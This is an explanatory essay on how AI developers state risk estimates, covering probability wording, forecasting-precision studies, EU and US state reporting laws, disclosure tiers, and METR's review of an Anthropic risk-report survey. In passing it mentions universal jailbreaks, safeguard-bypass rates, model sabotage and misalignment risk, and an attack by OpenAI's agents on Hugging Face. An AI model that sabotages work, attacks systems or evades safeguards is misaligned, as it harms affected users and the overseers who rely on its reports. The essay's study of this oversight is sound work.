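Psychologists study how people interpret vague estimates by asking them to assign probabilities to words. In research that Mellers and colleagues cite, the middle half of the answers for "possible" spanned up to 43 percentage points.

The same person may also read a phrase differently depending on how severe, desirable and common the event is. Most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted meant a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain. If readers treat "low" in the same way, they will assign different probabilities to a "low" risk of rude replies and a "low" risk of a mass-casualty attack, even if the developer meant the same probability by both.

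Some organisations define the words they use for probability. The 2015 guidance for American intelligence analysts assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses "likely" for anything from 66% upwards. A probability of 85% is "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report.

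Definitions help only if authors use the defined words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The report printed the seven-level scale but used none of its terms in the key judgments. Instead, the CIA and the FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence".

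Confidence differs from probability. For example, someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Readers of the 2017 report couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence was weaker. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence.

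### What coarse categories throw away

Many analysts defend vague words by arguing that using numbers would imply more knowledge than they have. If they are right, rounding their numerical forecasts into broad categories should not make the forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

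They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

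The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and the second is the irreducible noise. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating what they believe.

The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the scores. Three bins correspond to low, medium and high confidence. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which show only that the author thinks a claim is more likely true than false. The table shows the increase in the Brier score on the median question, with the mean in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

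| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 unequal bins (the 2015 intelligence scale) | 0.9% (0.7%) | 0.6% (0.5%) | 1.7% (6.1%) |
| 7 equal bins | 1.2% (1.9%) | 0.2% (0.5%) | 10.2% (40.4%) |
| 3 bins | 7.3% (11.8%) | 3.6% (5.9%) | 54.7% (236.1%) |
| 2 bins | 22.1% (31.4%) | 9.9% (15.0%) | 141.7% (562.0%) |

Expressing estimates with a set of seven well-chosen words instead of numbers reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little, while using only three words reduced it noticeably more. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because their numerical estimates contained the most information.

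The largest percentages overstate the loss. Suppose a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, so her score is 0.0004. With two bins, her 2% becomes 25% and her score becomes 0.0625, about 156 times as high. A few questions like this can dominate the mean, so the medians are a better guide to the usual loss.

Precision also mattered less for events further in the future. An earlier draft of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), gives results by time horizon for a smaller set of 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. It excludes the easiest short-term forecasts, those made with near certainty in a question's last two weeks. The table shows the median losses.

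| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, up to 29 days ahead | All forecasters, 83 days or more | Superforecasters, up to 29 days | Superforecasters, 83 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 equal bins | 2.6% | 0.7% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| 3 bins | 11.7% | 3.3% | 312% | 21.0% |
| 2 bins | 42.0% | 11.5% | 757% | 62.7% |

Even at the longer horizon, sorting forecasts into three bins lost information. But the tournament's questions all closed while it was running, and the average forecast in the final study was made only 76 days before its question closed. The results therefore can't show how much precision improves a forecast about the next five years.

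Forecasters could learn to be usefully precise. For each person, the researchers looked for the smallest number of bins that caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. That number was about three for a typical untrained person working alone and averaged 11.3 for superforecasters. An hour of randomly assigned training in probability added about 0.6 of a bin. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for each forecaster's accuracy.

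### Problems with the rounding test

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis points out that rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates to the nearest 10% may still reduce their accuracy, even though no statistically significant loss shows up. The scoring formula supports this. If a forecaster's probabilities are right and spread evenly across a bin of width w, rounding worsens her average score by w²/12. For bins 10 points wide, that is 0.0008, or about 0.5% of the average score of 0.153, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred questions. But by the same calculation, most readers lose little by seeing 10% instead of 12%.

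The count of useful bins has the same weakness. A person who answers more questions provides more data, so the test can detect smaller losses and her count will tend to be higher. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the benefits of experience.

The blogger niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects that rounding can improve a forecast by luck, when it moves the number towards the outcome. Rounding also pulls bad forecasts towards 50%, which can make a forecaster who is worse than chance look better. These effects matter most in small datasets, and niplav accepts that the lucky improvements mostly cancel out in large ones, so they are a weak objection to a study of this size.

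A more serious objection is that equal bins treat the step from 96% to 99.99999% like the step from 51% to 55%, although the first cuts the chance of being wrong from 1 in 25 to 1 in 10 million. niplav proposes converting each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out the ends of the scale. An analyst then measures how much random noise must be added to the forecasts to make the score clearly worse. The less noise this takes, the more precise the forecasts are. This method avoids the lucky jumps that rounding causes, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as "clearly worse", and niplav's cut-off was arbitrary.

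The ends of the probability scale matter for AI because many of the worst risks are thought to be improbable. Calling a 0.01% risk 4% adds only about 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. But if the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit of a release, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm at 0.01% and falls well below it at 4%. The researchers also tried a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but they had to change forecasts of 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people can tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk.

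The study shows that ordinary forecasters were often too confident in forecasts near 0% or 100%. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the midpoint of the outermost of seven bins, the median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, although the mean got worse. For superforecasters, the median score got 32% worse. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but the medians suggest that this depends on who is forecasting.

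### When decision-makers see numbers

A computer rounded the estimates in the tournament study, so the study measures how much information rounding discards, not how readers use what remains. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, studied readers directly in survey experiments with national security professionals. Critics had warned that exact numbers could bias readers, for example by making a risky plan look more scientific than it was.

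In experiments, decision-makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more open to gathering further information. *How Quantifying Probability Assessments Influences Analysis and Decision*, a working paper on the experiments, concludes that the results disconfirm the idea that numerical probabilities bias decision-makers toward action.

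When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who were least accurate. The researchers think training may be able to correct this.

These results support giving numbers to decision-makers, but only if someone checks how accurate the estimators are. Suppose the true chance that the invented company's model is dangerous is 5%, but a safety researcher who would have written "low" is told to give a number and writes 1%. In the earlier example with optional safeguards, the vice-president should use them if the chance of danger is above 2.5%. Because of the 1% estimate, she would release the model without them, and the expected result would be 5 instead of 7. The company could reduce the risk of such errors by having its researchers forecast results they can soon check, such as those of next month's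 jailbreak tests, and showing them how often they were right.

More caution isn't always better, since some of the extra information can't change the decision. Survey experiments also measure what people say about a proposal on paper, and they may act differently when a launch date or a colleague's job depends on the answer.

### A range, or a best estimate and its resilience

Authors with weak evidence often round their estimates or add "roughly" to show their doubt. Lewis argues that this throws away information without telling readers how uncertain the author is. "Roughly 1,000" could mean that the author is unsure of the last digit or the first.

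He recommends stating the best estimate together with its resilience, meaning how far the author expects it to move with more work. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which he would expect to change by 6 points after another five hours of research. Two estimates of 50% can differ greatly in resilience. More thought will hardly change the estimate that a coin will land heads. But if someone gives a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of, a few seconds online would move her estimate close to 0% or 100%.

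An estimate's resilience matters when a decision-maker can wait. Suppose two models each have an 8% chance of being dangerous, and the vice-president can only release or delay. No available test would change the estimate for the first model. For the second, a month of testing would move it to either 1% or 15%, with equal chances. Releasing either model now has an expected result of 2. If she tests the second model first, half the time she will release it, with an expected result of 9, and half the time she will delay, with a result of 0. That averages 4.5, so the test is worth up to 2.5, even though 8% is an accurate estimate for both models before testing.

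The more familiar alternative is a range, which suits quantities that someone will eventually measure, such as a model's score on a new test. A range is harder to interpret for the probability of a single event, because people can observe whether the event happens but not whether its "true" chance was 3%. For such cases, Lewis suggests giving a range for what a better-informed forecaster would say.

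Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk as "low" is a useful test of both methods. Both require defining an event first, such as the model causing more than $100 million of damage within a year by acting on aims its developer did not intend. The figures below are invented.

- **As a range:** "The probability is between 0.1% and 5%."
- **As a best estimate with resilience:** "The probability is about 1%. Three more months of testing would probably lower it to about 0.5%, but there is a 1-in-20 chance that they would raise it to about 10%."

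Both versions are more informative than "low", but the range leaves the vice-president to guess which values in it are most likely. If she takes the midpoint, 2.55%, she will narrowly decide to use safeguards. If she thinks in multiples and takes the geometric mean, about 0.7%, she will release the model without them. The second version gives her a figure to act on and shows what waiting could achieve. With the payoffs used earlier, three months of testing would raise her expected result by only about 0.3, so she should release now unless the delay itself would lower it by less than that.

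An estimate that includes how it might later change is harder to write than a single number. The average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, has to match today's estimate, because an author who expects to raise her estimate should raise it now. For example, an author whose estimate is 1% might see a 95% chance that it will fall to 0.5% and a 5% chance that it will rise to 10%, which average to about 1%. A simpler phrase, such as "1%, give or take a point", would hide the small chance of a large rise, which is what a safety team most needs to know. An author who is overconfident about the risk may be just as overconfident that her estimate won't move much.

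If a report states an estimate's resilience, meaning how little the estimate is likely to change, readers can at least check that against later estimates. Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" within about three months in 2026. Without numbers, readers couldn't tell whether the estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or whether the company had thought such a change was likely.

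### From foreign policy to AI

Research on how people understand ordinary words such as "low" should apply fairly well to AI reports, because readers of a system card have no special training in what these words mean and the developer often hasn't defined them. A printed scale linking words to numbers would help, as long as the authors used it and repeated the numbers beside the words.

The evidence on precise forecasts applies best to AI questions like those in the tournament, such as whether outside testers will find a universal jailbreak within two months. These have clear answers that arrive soon enough for forecasters to learn from them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that if people can make precise forecasts in a field as difficult as world politics, they may also be able to in fields with better data, such as medicine and climate science. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe, however,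 have less adequate data than forecasters of world politics.

An AI company could test its own readers by randomly assigning them to see the same finding as a word, a number, a range or a best estimate with resilience, then asking whether they would release the model. The company would need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in the share who would restrict the model. Few companies have that many people who make release decisions, so most of the participants would have to be stand-ins. A smaller test could still show whether the company's managers interpret "low" in roughly the same way.

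## What reporting rules require and what is withheld from the public

A manager who reads in a report that a risk is "low" can ask the safety team what it meant, but people outside the company have only what the developer publishes and what the law requires it to tell a regulator. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have adopted rules for these reports. The EU requires developers to give most of the detail to a regulator, while the states rely mainly on published summaries.

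### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and companies may show in other ways that they comply. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026.

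A developer that signs the Code writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and normally delivers it by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's severe risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include every test result that bears on those risks, explain how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

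Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to check it for faults. If a fault such as a blank answer affects 10% of runs, five random samples have only a 41% chance of including an affected run. Thirty samples would raise that chance to 96%, and the AI Office can ask for more than five.

The Code requires less detail about the conclusion. Developers must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". The AI Office could receive every score and a set of transcripts and still not know whether the developer meant a 1% or a 10% chance of harm. It could check the word against the measurable risk tiers that developers must also define, and against the safety margin they must leave for problems such as weak testing.

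Signatories can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce severe risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) emphasizes public disclosure more. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can do this in a system card. The Act doesn't set a minimum length or require sample sizes, margins of error or example questions, so a 300-page card and a few paragraphs could both comply.

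A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe, as far as those concerns allow, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. Readers at least learn that the evidence exists, and they can ask someone with access to look at it.

California has separate requirements for models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for these models, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to the summaries, and the state's public-records law doesn't cover them. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements while amending it.

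The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The ban might discourage precision, since an exact figure is easier for a prosecutor to disprove than "the risk is low", but an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens this incentive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the Act, treats the level of detail in developers' published safety policies as one of California's choices in implementing it.

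New York's legislators repealed the first version of their law and replaced it with a new article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This version brings key definitions into line with California's but lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, so the office may be able to ask for more detail later without a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text kept safety plans, transparency reports and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but dropped the earlier drafts' outside audits.

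Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so an audit could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without showing that the tests were good. The bill also has rules on publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). As in California, a state emergency agency receives summaries of the risks from internal use. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must report critical incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois borrowed many core duties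 from the other two states, though the three may not allow exactly the same redactions.

| Rules | Main readers | What developers must provide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | Full justification, all relevant results, methods, random samples | Voluntary; enforcement of the underlying duties due from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The public; an emergency agency for internal use | Safety policy; summaries of risk assessments and results | Enacted September 2025 |
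| New York RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Safety plans, transparency reports, incident reports | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public, auditors, an emergency agency, the attorney general | Safety policy, summaries, incident reports, annual audit | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The state laws let developers describe a test in almost any way they like. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, is much more specific. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 items in six groups. Usually no more than 23 apply to one test because some are alternatives, such as the items for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by an AI model.

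| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and threat that the test concerns; what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Design and marking | The number of items; their type and scoring; how the authors wrote and checked the marking criteria. For human markers, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. For an AI marker, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with other markers |
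| Drawing out the model's ability | The exact version; which safeguards were active; the prompts, tools and other techniques, in detail |
| Results | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how the testers got their best performance; or why there were none, and another point of comparison |
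| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have overturned it; forecasts for the near future; time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which did not exist when the reports were written. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Two people separately scored most tests, and the group then settled disagreements and invited comments from the companies. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were also applying their own standard.

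Of the 23 items, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Individual tests met far fewer. One of o3's tests met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. Each developer could therefore improve its reports a good deal by copying what the others already did.

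A count of items doesn't show which omissions matter. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level. On one of the tests, though, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini.

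The format of a test can matter as much. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers who compared only the 59% scores would have missed this improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about the difference.

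No report met the other seven items. None printed an example question. Anthropic, for instance, used a private test of only 33 questions about biological weapons, and without an example readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning. None fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. None specified what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion, an omission Mowshowitz complained about in Anthropic's 2026 results. A developer could correct this omission in a few sentences without revealing anything about weapons.

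The study covers three reports from one season, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The study also leaves out attacks by expert testers and trials with human participants, which STREAM's first version doesn't cover.

### Results before and after safeguards

Under STREAM, a report should state which safeguards were active during a test. The EU Code goes further and requires developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, also recommends publishing overall risk levels before and after safeguards.

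Suppose the invented company's next model completes 60% of its hacking tasks without safeguards and 3% with them. A report that gave only the 3% wouldn't show whether the model was a poor hacker or a good one behind strong filters. If a share b of attackers get past the filters and then do as well as with the unprotected model, the average success rate is

60% × b + 3% × (1 − b)

This is 8.7% if one attacker in ten gets past the filters and 31.5% if half do. It is 60% for someone who steals the model and removes the filters. The company needs the figures both with and without filters to decide whether to improve its filters or its defences against theft.

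A model's score with safeguards on is less stable than its score with them off, because it depends on how hard the testers tried to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. A developer should therefore publish the score with the test date and the amount of effort the testers put in. Exact scores for both conditions also show attackers how much they would gain by defeating the safeguards. Broad levels reveal less and are often enough for customers and the public.

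### Why some detail stays private

A transcript of a successful attack can serve as instructions. Even a general description can do harm by drawing attention to a kind of misuse that few people had considered, which the Forum calls an attention hazard. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of later models' training data. Some details are also worth money, such as the data and techniques that make a model better at biology.

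These reasons justify withholding information from different people and for different lengths of time. A working attack is dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw. A test question must stay secret as long as anyone uses the test. Trade secrets justify keeping a document from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to confidentiality.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general methods, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings, the limitations and one example question with hazardous details removed. None of the three reports in the STREAM study provided such an example. The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, who can see full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and a closer interpretation of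 the results. Only the developer and a few others, such as national security agencies, see the last tier, which covers training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. Developers may share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The tiers conflict with STREAM over how much to publish about the way testers draw out a model's abilities. STREAM asks for a detailed public account, while the Forum reserves the details for trusted networks, although it notes that many experts want them published. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours of work involved or the general approach. Even that would have helped readers of the invented company's 31% figure, who needed to know about the one-hour limit. Reed and colleagues propose that an independent party read the full account and state publicly that the testing followed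 good practice.

The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. If they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more transparency so that outsiders can check the claim. This makes sense, because details about a model without the ability are of little use to attackers. But it means that the public learns least about the most dangerous models, and a sudden drop in detail could reveal that a model had crossed the threshold.

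By contrast, guidance from an international network of government institutes advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible and then decide deliberately what to leave out. Canada's institute published the guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, for the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES). It says evaluators should at least state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They should also nearly always give a confidence interval.

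The Forum recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. If it is unclear whether a detail is dangerous, the Forum's rule keeps it private, while the network's rule favours publishing it. The network still says evaluators should withhold some material, including hazardous test questions, methods for getting past safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might train on. Evaluators can instead describe how they wrote and checked the hazardous questions, or publish harmless imitations.

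Holding back part of a test also helps to detect leaks, because a model that has seen the public questions will do better on them than on the private ones. This requires a fairly large private set. If a model scores about 70% on the public part of a 1,000-item test and 60% on the private part, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about ±7.5 points with 200 private items, which makes the gap clear evidence of a difference. With 50 private items, the margin is about ±14 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

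### Who decides what to publish

Developers currently make most of these choices themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry can't develop safety standards on the basis of private judgement. She thinks reducing the risk that people lose control of AI systems will probably take technical standards that apply to every company, and that nobody can agree on standards without knowing what each company does now and how well it works. In her view, more evidence is the most urgent need, because companies' present claims are too general for an auditor to confirm or refute.

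She gives several reasons why that evidence should be public. Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published documents. Outside scientists would suffer in a catastrophe but wouldn't share the profits of going faster, so they may weigh speed against safety differently. And if evaluators publish their evidence along with their verdicts, others can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company.

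Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Such a reader could question METR's reasoning but couldn't rerun its analysis, and would have to trust METR's choice of what to include.

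Her argument is strongest for evidence about monitoring and training methods, which other companies need in order to copy what works. It is weaker for weapons tests, where details could help an attacker and a few government specialists can do much of the checking. Developers' commercial reasons for withholding details are harder for outsiders to judge, because a redaction looks the same whether it protects a real trade secret, as a training method may be, or helps the company avoid lawsuits or embarrassment.

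In autumn 2026, the argument turned to editorial control, meaning who has the final say over an outside evaluator's report. In an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, a start-up investor accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting independent scrutiny only if they could decide what the public learned. But according to the same column, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had called for editorial independence. The column is evidence of distrust, but it cites no finding that either company blocked.

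The columnist's proposed rules are more useful than the accusation. Evaluators would control their technical conclusions. Companies could correct errors, add evidence and point out passages that would create a security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to remove from the public version. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement would stay on the record.

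The EU Code protects outside evaluators who test a model after release, provided that they follow certain rules. A developer can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The Code doesn't say who decides whether a case is exceptional. When developers attach outside reports to their model reports, evaluators keep control over publication only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A company could therefore limit what an evaluator may publish by writing strict confidentiality terms into the contract before testing begins.

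### A report in layers

The AAIMES Network recommends "layered disclosure", in which the public, trusted bodies and the developer get different amounts of detail. A single report could do this with a short conclusion, a technical body and a restricted annex.

| Layer | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, one page | Everyone | The model passed 31% of hacking tasks, with one attempt and one hour for each. The company would have restricted it at 50%. More time might raise the score. |
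| Technical body | Outside experts, customers, rival developers | Results for each practice server, with margins of error; tools and prompts in outline; results before and after safeguards; one harmless example task; a list of what the annex contains |
| Restricted annex | Government specialists and chosen evaluators | All 200 tasks, full transcripts, and any working methods for getting past the safeguards |

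Splitting a report into a conclusion and an annex is better than choosing one level of detail for everybody. The conclusion saves time for readers who would never finish a long card, and the annex lets someone check the dangerous material. *Trust but Verify* uses the first half of this approach, with an opening part for general readers, chapter introductions that give each core argument, and further detail for officials who have to carry out the law.

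More layers also give a report more places to contradict itself, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5 did on its misalignment rating. Authors can reduce this risk by copying each figure in the conclusion from the body and citing the page.

A restricted annex is useful only if its readers have the time, skill and authority to challenge it. The EU's AI Office is due to receive the full evidence and can ask for more. California's emergency office receives only summaries of the risks from internal use, so its staff can question the developer's reasoning but can't check it against the results. A law that gives an agency a restricted annex should also give the agency specialists to read it.

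Other readers need to know what those specialists found. The expert could state that the transcripts support the score of 31%, that a longer time limit was not tested, and that no other result in the annex points to a higher level of risk. This would be much more informative than "An independent expert has reviewed the annex." Reed and colleagues already accept statements by outside parties in place of details that a developer withholds for security reasons.

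The company would also have an incentive to put embarrassing results in the annex along with dangerous ones. To make this harder, the public list of contents could give each item's subject, the reason for withholding it, the name of the person who approved that decision, and a review date. An entry might read: "Transcripts of three successful attacks, 14 pages, withheld until the server's manufacturer fixes the flaw, review due in March." If March passed with no release or explanation, outsiders would know to ask for the transcripts.

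## What outside review of published risk reports has found

Readers can see from a public list of withheld material that something is missing, but only someone who has seen the material can judge whether it would change the conclusion. Anthropic's risk reports are the main example, because the company has repeatedly shown private material to METR, the non-profit that developed the time horizon, and METR has published its assessments. For a pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the text it had redacted and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR published reviews of two more Anthropic reports in spring 2026. All these outside reviews cover one company and come from one reviewer, so they are better evidence of how a risk report can go wrong than of how often it happens.

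### What Anthropic's policy asks for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must set out the catastrophes it worries about, the test results and other evidence on each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what its last report described. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

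The policy doesn't specify how finely Anthropic must state a risk. A rating of "very low", with no number and no definition, satisfies it.

Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report to obey the law, to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, or for other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to briefly justify it. At least 200 employees see the full text. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it.

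Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to get a review of a heavily redacted report on a weaker model, or of a complete report on a highly capable one. The company decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Anthropic briefs on risk, can also request a review.

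Reviewers have to say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risk and, separately, whether its reasoning is strong. They also explain any disagreements, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge the redactions. METR also assessed information and reasoning separately in its 2026 reviews, and reached quite different verdicts on the two.

### Sixteen answers to one question

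Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) devotes five of its about 100 pages to automated research. The risk is that AI takes over research in a field such as AI itself and speeds it up enough to upset the balance of power, or that models with dangerous goals of their own cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below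 50%. Anthropic contacted the five who gave other answers and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's most damaging criticism of the survey is that its answer options were too coarse. People who all put the chance at 1% would tick the same box as people who all put it at 45%, and surveying 1,600 people instead of 16 wouldn't distinguish the two groups. A decision could easily depend on that difference, as it did for the vice-president who would release a model below 10% and delay it above. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

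METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, however they express their answers. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys that ask for such estimates. A finer scale would make overconfident answers easier to see, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

METR considered the small sample a minor issue. The five people who first gave a higher answer made up 31% of the sample. The Wilson interval for that share is 14% to 56%, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how common the view was among similar staff.

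Another minor issue was that the survey's framing let staff tell which answer would be more convenient. The title mentioned ASL-4, the level above the ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic was using, and the opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs on whether the model needed ASL-4 safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

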